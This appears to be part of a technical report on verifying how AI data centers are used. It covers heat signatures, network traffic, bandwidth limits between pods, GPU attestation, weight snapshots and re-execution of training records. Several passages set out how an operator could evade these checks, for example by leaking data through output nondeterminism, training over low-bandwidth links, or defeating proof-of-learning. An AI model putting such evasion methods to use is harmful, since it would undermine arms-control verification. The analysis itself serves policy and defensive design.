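Even a perfect heat sensor would miss the once-a-second cycle that a power meter can detect, because water and metal take time to warm up and cool down. In the simplest model, the cooling system is a single tank that stores $H$ joules for every degree it warms. The chips supply heat at a rate $P$. The tank releases heat at a rate $Q$, which is proportional to how much warmer it is than the outside air:

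$$H\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - Q, \qquad Q = G\,T$$

Here $T$ is the temperature difference and $G$ is the heat released per degree. Replacing $T$ with $Q/G$ gives

$$t_c\,\frac{dQ}{dt} + Q = P, \qquad t_c = \frac{H}{G}$$

The time constant $t_c$ measures how slowly the system responds. If the chips stopped completely, the heat output would fall by 63% in that time. When the power swings smoothly with frequency $f$, the heat output swings at the same frequency, but its size shrinks to a fraction

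$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(2\pi f t_c)^2}}$$

A 100-megawatt training run whose power drops by 30% in each iteration has a swing of 30 megawatts. If each iteration takes one second and the time constant is 100 seconds, the fraction is about 1/628, which leaves a swing of 48 kilowatts. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from a measured site.

| Time for one cycle | Share that remains | What remains of a 30 MW swing |
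|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.16% | 48 kilowatts |
| 10 seconds | 1.6% | 480 kilowatts |
| 1 minute | 9.5% | 2.9 megawatts |
| 10 minutes | 69% | 21 megawatts |
| 1 hour | 98% | 30 megawatts |

If surface warming is proportional to heat output, a 48-kilowatt swing at the site in Uruguay would have changed the surface temperature by roughly a thousandth of a degree. The size of the swing depends on the assumed time constant: it would be 480 kilowatts with 10 seconds and about 5 kilowatts with 1,000 seconds. Cooling systems often pass heat through several loops in turn, and each loop would shrink the swing further.

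### Patterns over hours and weeks

Slower changes in computing load affect the heat released outside, so heat measurements could show a daily cycle, weeks of steady load, or a sudden stop. Each of these patterns has explanations besides the obvious one.

A site that serves users should produce more heat during the day, when people send more requests, but hot weather can also raise a site's heat output by making the cooling equipment work harder. If the chips draw a constant 100 megawatts and everything else at the site draws 5 megawatts at night and 20 on a hot afternoon, total heat output rises from 105 to 120 megawatts with no change in the computation. A verifier could correct for the weather, but would need to know how the cooling system works. The one in Uruguay, for example, switches between chillers and outside air depending on the temperature. An inference site may also have no daily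 cycle, because the operator can process batches of documents at night or serve users in several time zones. Landsat would miss a daily cycle because it passes at about 10:30 in the morning.

In simulations by Vercellino and colleagues, the load of a busy inference site was as steady as that of one long training run, so weeks of steady load may not distinguish the two. Inferring the purpose is even harder when a site runs both. At a 100-megawatt site, the same daily rise and fall of 10 megawatts could come from inference alone that varies by 10%, or from 60 megawatts of steady training beside 40 megawatts of inference that varies by 25%.

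Sudden stops are more informative, because chips in a large training run depend on one another. Teague and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw 150 megawatts, so a run the size of Meta's would draw about 25 megawatts, and much of that could disappear within seconds. With a time constant of 100 seconds, a one-minute stop would show up as a 45% drop in the run's heat output, and a five-minute stop as 95%.

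A single stop could equally come from a power fault, maintenance, or a batch of inference work that had finished. Repeated stops of the same size, each followed by a full recovery, would be harder to explain without one large synchronized job, though that job needn't be training. To record them, the verifier would need continuous measurements, such as those from thermometers and a flow meter on the cooling pipes. A power meter would record the same stops more sharply. If each stop lasted ten minutes, only about one satellite image in 18 would be taken during a stop, and it would look like an image of a partly idle site.

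### What a site's design suggests

A data center's location is weak evidence of its purpose. Training doesn't need to be near users, but operators have other reasons to build in remote places. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that companies are planning gigawatt sites in states like Texas because natural gas is plentiful and regulation is lighter. A remote site can also serve users. Light in optical fiber covers 1,000 kilometers in about 5 milliseconds, so a data center that far away adds about 10 milliseconds to an exchange, which hardly matters for an answer that takes several seconds to generate. Services that need near-instant responses have a stronger reason to be close to their users, but a site near a city can also train models at night.

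Density is somewhat better evidence. Teague and colleagues report that copper links between racks work up to about 3 meters, and optical links to the first layer of switches up to about 50 meters, so the builder of a large training cluster has to pack its racks closely. A site with widely scattered machines would be poorly suited to a large training run. However, a model too large for one chip also needs fast links between chips during inference, so a dense site may have been built for training or inference.

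Fast connections between buildings would suggest that the owner wants to use them as a single machine. Satellite images might show workers digging a cable trench, but they can't show how much data the fiber carries. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center if they have the same owner or operator, but says the buildings may or may not be networked together.

Backup power may also hint at a site's purpose. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak demand. An outage disrupts training less than a public service, because a training run can restart from a saved copy of the model, while users notice the interruption at once. But the owner may have limited backup to save money, or because it can redirect users to another site.

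Cooling and satellite images show, at most, what the owner planned when it ordered the building. Companies often rent capacity to one another under secret agreements, and Epoch AI's entry for Omaha lists Google DeepMind, Google's own AI laboratory, only as a "speculative" user. The operator can also switch the chips from training to inference by loading different software, whereas rebuilding a site takes months or years.

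## What network traffic reveals

Switching a site from inference to training changes what its machines send each other. During training, groups of chips exchange gradients as large as the model itself. In inference, the site receives a prompt and returns an answer, both usually just text. A verifier that can measure or limit this traffic may be able to tell the two apart.

Data centers carry three kinds of traffic. Chips in the same building exchange data, including training gradients, over an internal network, whose links can exceed 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 50 gigabytes per second. Gradients normally stay on this network. Long-distance fiber carries data between buildings and sites. An uplink carries all traffic between the site and the outside world, including prompts and answers. The uplink is the easiest to monitor because it has few cables.

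### How much training and inference send

Engineers call each copy of the model in a large training run a replica. The $N$ replicas in a run often average their gradients with a method called ring all-reduce. Each replica divides its gradient into $N$ equal pieces and sends data only to the next replica in the ring:

1. Each replica sends a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After $N-1$ rounds, every replica holds the complete total for one piece.
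2. The replicas pass the completed pieces around the ring. After another $N-1$ rounds, every replica has all of them.

A replica therefore sends one piece in each of $2(N-1)$ rounds. If the whole gradient takes up $G$ bytes, the amount it sends per step is

$$V = 2(N-1)\cdot\frac{G}{N} = \frac{2(N-1)}{N}\,G$$

Each replica sends data equal to the size of the gradient when there are two replicas, and approaching twice that size when there are many. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, applies the same factor to whole data centers that train one model together.

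Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), each gradient value takes 2 bytes, and a training step takes 10 seconds. The gradient is 140 gigabytes (GB), so with many replicas each one sends about 280 GB per step, or 28 GB per second. If a replica of the same model instead serves users and handles 10,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each, its token traffic is 40 kilobytes per second. These values are assumed, but they show how large the gap between training and serving traffic can be.

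| What one replica does | Average amount sent | Compared with bare tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and synchronizes at every step | 28 GB/s | 700,000 times |
| Trains and synchronizes every 500 steps | 56 MB/s | 1,400 times |
| Serves users, with each token in its own message | 2 MB/s | 50 times |
| Serves users, bare tokens only | 40 kB/s | 1 |

The third row includes the formatting that chatbots may add to their text. A service that shows an answer as the model writes it may wrap every token in about 200 bytes of formatting, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). With that formatting, and with training that synchronizes every 500 steps, the gap shrinks from a factor of 700,000 to 28.

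Scher and Thiergart did a similar calculation from Meta's published figures for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each replica occupied 128 H100s and finished a training step in 6.2 seconds, which gives 131 GB/s of gradients in each direction. For inference they estimated 85 kB/s of tokens, about 1.5 million times less. They counted the gradient only once each way, so a ring all-reduce would nearly double the training figure. The inference figure is less certain because they extrapolated it from a test on 16 GPUs and found little public data on large inference clusters.

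### Limits on bandwidth between groups of chips

A verifier could use this gap to make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to restrict how chips connect. The first groups a fixed set of chips into a pod, with fast links inside it and very slow links to anything outside. The second sets an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect, or on their total bandwidth.

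Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into pods of 128, using special network equipment that operators could add to existing sites. Traffic between pods would be limited to 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), or 125 kB/s, in each direction. They started from Llama's 131 GB/s and assumed that better methods could make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times rarer, which leaves 13.1 MB/s. A limit roughly 100 times below that would make even this more efficient training about 100 times slower, while still allowing 85 kB/s of tokens. The limit would be too low to include the formatting around streamed tokens, so the operator would have to add that outside the pod.

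At 125 kB/s, a pod would take about 75 days to load the Llama model into memory. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that allows fast transfers perhaps once every 48 hours. At the pace of Llama's training, pods that could exchange updates only during those transfers would train separately for about 28,000 steps at a time, far more than the 500 steps in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite.

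Each pod could also hold only some of a model's layers. The pods would then exchange intermediate results for every token instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 pods arranged this way could train on only 12.5 tokens a second under the limit, or 1,250 if they compressed the data by a factor of 100. Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

This approach is appealing because the verifier never sees the operator's code, data or weights, and doesn't have to trust the operator's chips. Inspectors and cameras can check the equipment and the position of the switches, but the verifier must also be sure that the pods have no other connection. A hidden radio link at the speed of a 5G phone, about 500 Mb/s, would be 500 times the limit, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. In 2024 they thought the system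 would take less than two years to develop, but they offer only a design and a sample calculation, with no test on real machines.

### Training over slow connections

Scher and Thiergart's allowance for better methods comes to a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic. It was a rough guess based on early experiments with methods such as DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google researchers introduced in 2023. In DiLoCo, each replica trains alone for $H$ steps and then reports how far its weights have moved. If all replicas started from weights $w_{\text{start}}$ and replica $k$ ended at $w_k$, the average movement is

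$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(w_{\text{start}} - w_k\right)$$

The replicas use $\Delta$ like a gradient to update the shared model, then begin the next $H$ steps. The update contains as much data as an ordinary gradient, but the replicas exchange it $H$ times less often.

Synchronizing too rarely can make the model worse. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, a 150-million-parameter model did about as well with $H = 500$ as with constant synchronization, but a 1.1-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with $H = 125$. The 56 MB/s in the worked example may therefore be too low for a 70-billion-parameter model.

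In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what is probably the largest run of this kind with detailed public records. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. Anyone with a server of eight B200s could join, and up to 20 contributors took part at a time. On standard tests the model did roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and which is similar in size, so it was far from the frontier. Lidin and colleagues call theirs the largest collaborative run spread across the globe. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over a 1 Gb/s network, but the size of a run also depends on how much text the model learns from.

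Training Covenant-72B took about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, assuming about six operations per weight for each token. The run would have required approval under the 2025 draft treaty, and it used almost half the number of operations at which the treaty would ban training outright. No contributor needed a building that a satellite could identify as a data center.

The contributors exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them with a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Each sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, rounded to 2 bits, and carried what it left out over to later rounds. Recording the position of each value takes another 12 bits, so the update comes to

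$$\frac{64 \times (2+12)}{4{,}096} \approx 0.22 \text{ bits per weight}$$

or about 2 GB, compared with 144 GB for a full gradient at 2 bytes per value. Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. They assume connections of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. Those figures don't fit together, because uploading 2 GB at 110 Mb/s takes more than two minutes, so the real connections were probably faster.

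Large companies are also working on training models across distant data centers over low-bandwidth links. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, announced that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. The run was about as fast as the same method within one data center, and more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. In its paper, the Google team calls the comparison with conventional training "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would arrange for more bandwidth.

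### What these runs mean for bandwidth rules

A limit of 1 Mb/s would still have stopped a run like the one behind Covenant-72B. After each 20 minutes of computation, a contributor would have needed more than four hours to upload its own 2 GB update and three and a half days to download those of 19 others. A limit of 1 Gb/s, the speed of an ordinary Ethernet cable, would have slowed the run by about a quarter at most. A useful limit therefore has to be close to what text inference needs, which is far below the speed of ordinary network equipment.

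The margin is also shrinking. Each contributor to Covenant-72B uploaded about 2,200 times less data than if it had sent a full 16-bit gradient at every step, which is already a good part of the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart allowed for. It is hard to say how much further compression can go. When the Google team compressed every value in a 2-billion-parameter model's updates to 4 bits, the model's error rose by only 0.09%, but at 2 bits it rose by 32%. The Covenant-72B contributors used 2 bits, but only for a few selected values, and they carried the rounding errors forward into later updates. *SPICE* (2026) reports further gains from exchanging fewer values with more partners.

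Researchers draw different conclusions from this trend. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that limits on chip connections will quickly lose their effect as distributed training improves. Scher and Thiergart think the gap between gradients and tokens is unlikely to close completely, though the limit may have to change over time. Both could be right. A limit that inspectors lower every year could keep working at the sites they visit, but it wouldn't affect servers they don't know about.

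Low-communication training also weakens the evidence from traffic between sites. With conventional training, two distant data centers training one large model together would have to exchange hundreds of gigabits a second, so a verifier could take low traffic on the fiber between them as evidence that they weren't. The links in Google's run carried at most 5 Gb/s. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 100,000 GPUs could send its users 320 Gb/s of streamed text. An exchange of 5 Gb/s would add less than 2% to that traffic.

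### Heavy traffic during inference

A verifier that measures traffic without limiting it also has to allow for inference that moves a lot of data. The 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B does not fit in the memory of eight H100s, so an operator has to spread it over more chips even to answer one question, and those chips exchange intermediate results for every token. Large flows inside a pod are therefore normal for both training and inference.

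Chatbot services that process prompts and generate answers on separate servers may also send large amounts of data between pods, because the stored results for each prompt have to be sent from one group of servers to the other. A model built like Covenant-72B has 80 layers, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, that is about 330 kB for every token of the prompt, or 3.3 GB/s for 10,000 tokens a second. This is almost 60 times the 56 MB/s of a training replica that synchronizes every 500 steps. A verifier that looked only at volume might therefore mistake the chatbot for a training run and miss the actual training run.

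The 1 Mb/s limit would make such a service impossible unless the operator kept both stages inside one pod. It could also rule out models that produce images, audio or video, which Scher and Thiergart suggest placing in separate pods with closer supervision. The limit is less effective against training when most of the computation goes into generating text for the model to learn from, as it can in reinforcement learning, because pods could do that part at full speed.

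### Recording traffic for later checks

The content of network traffic is much less ambiguous than its volume. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that would copy the traffic to a small cluster of computers trusted by both sides, which could compare it with the declared work. The cluster could in principle distinguish a gradient from a stored prompt. Baker and colleagues list the main parts as open problems: designing or finding suitable taps, building the trusted cluster, and working out how to show from the copied data that the chips ran only the declared work.

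Other designs monitor the edge of a cluster. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a 2025 report by Harack and co-authors introduced "digital perimeters", which commit an operator to a record of the cluster's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues build on that idea with their Secure Gateway Device, which would sit on a site's uplink. For each group of packets that enters or leaves, the device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

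Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that it produces the same output. If a share $p$ of the records is false, $k$ random checks find at least one false record with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1% of its records, but only a 27% chance if it falsified 0.01%.

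The device is meant to keep the results of a hidden training run from leaving the site unnoticed, though it can't directly reveal the run itself. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, and sending them out would create hashes that the operator couldn't innocently explain. To keep the operator from hiding messages in packet headers or timing, the device also overwrites unused parts of each header and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

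| Proposal | What the verifier has to trust | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limits between pods | The network equipment, and that pods have no other connection | Design with a sample calculation |
| Taps between chips | The taps, the computers that analyze the data, and the operator's keys if the traffic is encrypted | Outline, with the analysis unsolved |
| Secure Gateway Device | Its own parts of the device, the facility that reruns the work, and that the site has no other connection | Design with a software simulation |

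The gateway needs no processor that both sides trust. Passive splitters in the optical fiber give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends, so each can check the other. Cankaya and colleagues simulated the device in Python at about 39 Mb/s, roughly 8,000 times too slow for a site that sends 320 Gb/s. They argue that closing the gap is mostly an engineering problem, because equipment for the individual steps already runs at 100 Gb/s or more. Storing a year of the site's outgoing data would require about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, which they estimate is less than 1% of such a site's cost.

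Encryption hides the content of the data but not the amount, so bandwidth limits work equally well on encrypted traffic, while taps need the operator's keys. The gateway can hash encrypted data if the operator saves the keys and later gives them to the secure facility, or it can be placed behind the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic. Hashes can also reveal the operator's data to the verifier. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look up the match, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend hashing many tokens together.

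The largest remaining leak is in the model's output. Rerunning a model doesn't always give the same output, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could leak up to 40 Mb/s this way, enough to send out a terabyte in less than three days. Software that makes the output exactly repeatable would close most of this leak. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that this is possible with little loss of speed. However, the operator would also have to record exactly how it ran each job, and the verifier would need identical hardware or an accurate simulation of it.

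## What chips can attest about their own work

To rerun an operator's work, a verifier needs to know which hardware and software produced it. Recent AI chips can supply part of this information through attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded, using a key that the operator doesn't have. The operator's computers can deliver the statement to the verifier, because any change would invalidate the signature.

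Nvidia introduced the feature with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. It is part of what *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) calls GPU confidential computing. Nvidia's aim was commercial. For example, a bank that rents a GPU wants to know that the machine is genuine before sending it customer data. A verifier could use the same signed statements for a different purpose.

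### From a key in the chip to a signed result

Attestation on an Nvidia GPU works roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a secret key into the GPU. A certificate that leads back to Nvidia vouches for the key.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. It also takes measurements, which are essentially hashes of the firmware and settings.
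3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs it. An old report would contain the wrong nonce, so the operator can't reuse one.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the certificates, including whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for authentic firmware and drivers.

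According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, either the company's online service or a program on the customer's own machine can make the final comparison.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything in the attestation result. The current version has 31 detailed entries, such as the GPU's model and unique identity, its driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements matched, and whether the debugging tools are on. An optional entry identifies the links between GPUs and the switches that join them. No entry covers the program the GPU is running, the data it is processing or what happens to the output, so a GPU that passes every check could be training a model, serving one or sitting idle.

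Attestation can provide some evidence about the program if the operator encrypts it. Nvidia's *Attestation* describes a system in which a server must attest its processor and GPU before it receives the key to an encrypted program image or model. A verifier who controls the key and has read the program knows that only a machine with approved software could have decrypted it. That would be strong evidence of inference if the program can do nothing else. But many AI programs can both train and run models, depending on settings and data that they load later. The verifier would have to approve those too, and still wouldn't learn whether a hospital or an army received the answers.

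### Who vouches for the chip

The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. Nvidia signs and hosts the reference values, and it collects the IP addresses and device identities of GPUs that use its service. Intel offers combined attestation of its processors and Nvidia's GPUs, but Nvidia's service still checks the GPU. If China wanted to verify an American data center this way, it would have to rely on an American company's word about that company's own chips. One possible remedy, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem, is to scan a chip's physical layout and check that it matches the published design.

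Nvidia states that attestation confirms that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended", and it markets the feature as protection for customers' code and data. Unlike a bank and its cloud provider, an operator hiding a training run wants that protection to fail, and it has the chips in its own building. Researchers have shown physical attacks on trusted hardware, and Shavit assumes that an operator with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its attestation.

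Shavit proposes inspecting a sample of chips afterwards, since most physical attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly argues that treaty hardware should be designed to make tampering evident, as nuclear safeguards do, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic.

### Signed readings and signed counts

A chip could also sign readings of its own activity. Nvidia already sells a service close to this, Fleet Intelligence, which installs a program on each server that sends GPU telemetry to Nvidia and checks the GPUs' integrity daily or on demand. But Nvidia mentions a GPU signature only for the integrity measurements. The power and utilization readings pass through software on the operator's server, apparently unsigned by the GPU. The service also offers attestation only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell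 and Vera Rubin.

The telemetry classifiers tested so far need signed readings to work against an untrusted operator. If the GPU also numbered each reading before signing it, the operator couldn't drop one unnoticed. The classifier could run inside the protected part of the chip and report only "training" or "inference", which would reveal less about the operator's work. However, the signature would only prove where the label came from, and the classifier would still make the same mistakes.

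Counting operations would avoid the classifier's errors and would measure the amount of computation much better than an energy meter can. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Their readings are weak evidence if the operator is dishonest, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. A trustworthy version would need a counter that nobody can turn back, protected memory and a secure clock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses these parts.

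The circuitry itself could be small. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that spreads security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

A count of a chip's work does not show what class of computation the chip performed. To add up the counts for a training run, the verifier also has to know which chips worked together.

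### Stored snapshots of the weights

Shavit's proposal uses something that training always leaves in a chip's memory, namely the model's weights, or the chip's share of them in a large run. The scheme has three parts:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its share of the weights to the operator's storage. If the moments were predictable, the operator could prepare for them.
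2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy. It keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. Inspectors later pick chips at random and read their hashes. For each one, the operator has to produce a record of the training that led to those weights.

A few chips are enough to expose a large run, because every chip in the run collects evidence of it. Suppose a share $u$ of the operator's chips took part, each chip stores $f$ snapshots a day on average, and the inspectors look back over $m$ days. A randomly chosen chip then holds incriminating evidence with probability

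$$q = u\left(1-e^{-fm}\right)$$

and $s$ inspections find at least one such chip with probability $1-(1-q)^s$.

In Shavit's example, chips store one snapshot every ten days and inspectors look back 30 days, so a chip that took part in a training run has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot from it. About 314 H100s can perform $10^{25}$ operations in a year. If they are hidden among 100,000 chips, $q$ is about 0.3%, and 771 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding a chip with a snapshot from the run. For the 2025 draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ operations, the same formula gives about 7,600 inspections. Snapshots taken before a run reaches the limit don't prove a violation, so these figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit.

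The snapshots would also help tell training from inference, because a chip that is only serving a finished model has the same weights from one snapshot to the next. Shavit considers inference one of the easier cases, since the operator can show that the stored weights belong to a model it has already declared.

Scientific computing is harder to handle because the same chips can run climate models, which have no weights to record. In 2023, Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish such work from training. The proposal therefore lets operators exempt some chips, and its guarantee covers only the rest. The firmware would also have to find the weights in memory, and different programs store them in different places. Many older chips also lack the security features that the scheme needs.

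### A second processor as guard

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general device called a flexHEG. As Ansari describes it, a second processor sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data going in and out. It could count operations without counting any twice, record hashes of the training data, and certify that the chip did not do certain things. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys or permanently disable the chip.

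*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the device into new accelerators, retrofitting it to existing ones, and adapting the network card to do the same job. Retrofitting matters because operators have already installed many chips. Ansari writes that nobody has published how much the device would slow the chip, and that a single guard processor is a single point of failure. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be.

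| Mechanism | What it would establish | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU attestation | The chip is genuine and runs known firmware | In products |
| Keys released after attestation | Only an approved machine could open a certain program or model | In Nvidia's current reference design |
| Signed telemetry with a classifier | Whether the chip is training or running inference | Research prototypes of the classifier, using readings the chip does not sign |
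| Signed operation counts | How much the chip computed | On paper, though unprotected counters exist |
| Weight snapshots | Which model the chip held at random moments | On paper |
| FlexHEG | Amount of computation, data used, and compliance with rules | On paper |

Existing products for chip attestation serve customers who trust the manufacturer, but a treaty would depend on mechanisms that have not yet been built. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, plus four years for the new chips to become common enough. If they started at the end of 2026, a verifier could first rely on metering between 2032 and 2034.

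### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location is the one further property that a product now reports and that American law may soon require. The basic method is to time a reply. A server sends the chip a challenge that only its key can answer, and because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after $t$ seconds limits the distance $d$ to

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip at most 600 kilometers away. A slow reply proves nothing, because congestion also causes delay, so a verifier needs servers in many places. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

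Software in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from telemetry and network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TechRound reports that Nvidia compared the software's accuracy to that of other internet-based services, which suggests that it can detect a chip in the wrong country but not one in the wrong building.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence service. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, and Nvidia said it would also keep inspecting customers' sites. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave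 no timetable and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits.

The proposed Chip Security Act aims to stop chip smuggling to China. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require location tracking or remote shutdown. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips and would count periodic audits as such a mechanism.

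The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense act, which Congress had not yet passed.

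Even a strict version would add little to what a verifier knows about purpose. It applies to exports, so it wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States. A company in one country can also rent a chip in another without moving it.

### Rerunning samples of the record

Re-execution tests the operator's account of its work directly, by having the verifier rerun randomly chosen parts of the work on machines it trusts. The Secure Gateway Device would use this method to check a site's outside traffic, but the verifier can also use it to check a full record of the operator's computation if the operator commits to hashes of that record. The verifier has to choose the parts after the operator has committed, because an operator that knew the choice in advance would only have to make those parts correct.

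For training, the record consists of the program and its settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the weights at regular intervals. The verifier loads one copy, $W_i$, repeats the next $k$ steps on the recorded data, and compares its own result $W'_{i+k}$ with the operator's next copy. The segment passes if

$$\lVert W_{i+k}-W'_{i+k}\rVert < \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. If a share $p$ of the segments is false and the verifier reruns $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment follows the same formula as for the gateway's records:

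$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is about 95%. Reaching 95% takes about $3/p$ segments, almost regardless of the record's size, so a record with only 0.1% false segments takes about 3,000.

Shorter segments take less time to rerun but require more storage. Suppose a 100-day training run is divided into ten-minute segments. Rerunning 300 of them would take the original cluster 50 hours, and a trusted cluster one hundredth the size about seven months. With one-minute segments, the small cluster could rerun 300 in three weeks, but the operator would have to store 144,000 copies of the weights instead of 14,400. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, that is 20 petabytes instead of 2, plus the extra values that most training programs keep for each weight.

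The formula also assumes that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. If reruns expose only half the false segments they test, the 95% drops to 78%. Shavit reports that other researchers have defeated the original version of this test, called proof-of-learning, and that no provably secure version exists. A verifier faces a harder problem than the test's inventors did, because the operator knows the true record and might spend more computation on a false one than on the training run. Shavit suggests that operators commit to their data and settings before a run begins and start every run from random weights that the verifier can reproduce. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret.

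### Small differences between honest runs

Two honest runs of the same segment usually give slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can vary. For example, if a chip that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In training, such differences grow from step to step, which is another reason to rerun short segments.

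The tolerance has to allow for this. If it is too tight, honest operators will fail, especially when many segments are sampled. A test that wrongly fails one honest segment in 1,000 would fail at least one of 300 segments for about 26% of honest operators. The verifier can rerun a failed segment several times before accusing anyone, but this won't help if its chips differ consistently from the operator's. False segments can pass if the tolerance is too loose. Software that makes results exactly repeatable would remove the problem, and Baker and colleagues outline ways to do this for inference.

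### Keeping the record secret

The record contains most of what an AI company wants to protect. Shavit therefore proposes rerunning the segments on a trusted cluster that has no connection to the outside world. As with the gateway, the verifier itself sees only hashes, and it learns from the cluster whether the segments passed. The cluster could also test the finished model against the agreed rules. Building such a cluster would be difficult because its chips must closely resemble the operator's and it must be protected from tampering by either side.

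Cryptographic proofs could make the trusted cluster unnecessary. The operator would prove that a computation followed the declared program, without showing anyone the data. In 2023, Shavit considered these proofs too inefficient for large training runs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures their overhead on tasks that include small-scale training, and it lists seven open problems to solve before the proofs become practical.

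### Work that is missing from the record

Rerunning samples can show that the recorded work is genuine, but it can't find work the operator left out of the records. To detect that, the verifier has to count the chip-hours the records don't explain, as in the bookkeeping Scher and Thiergart describe.

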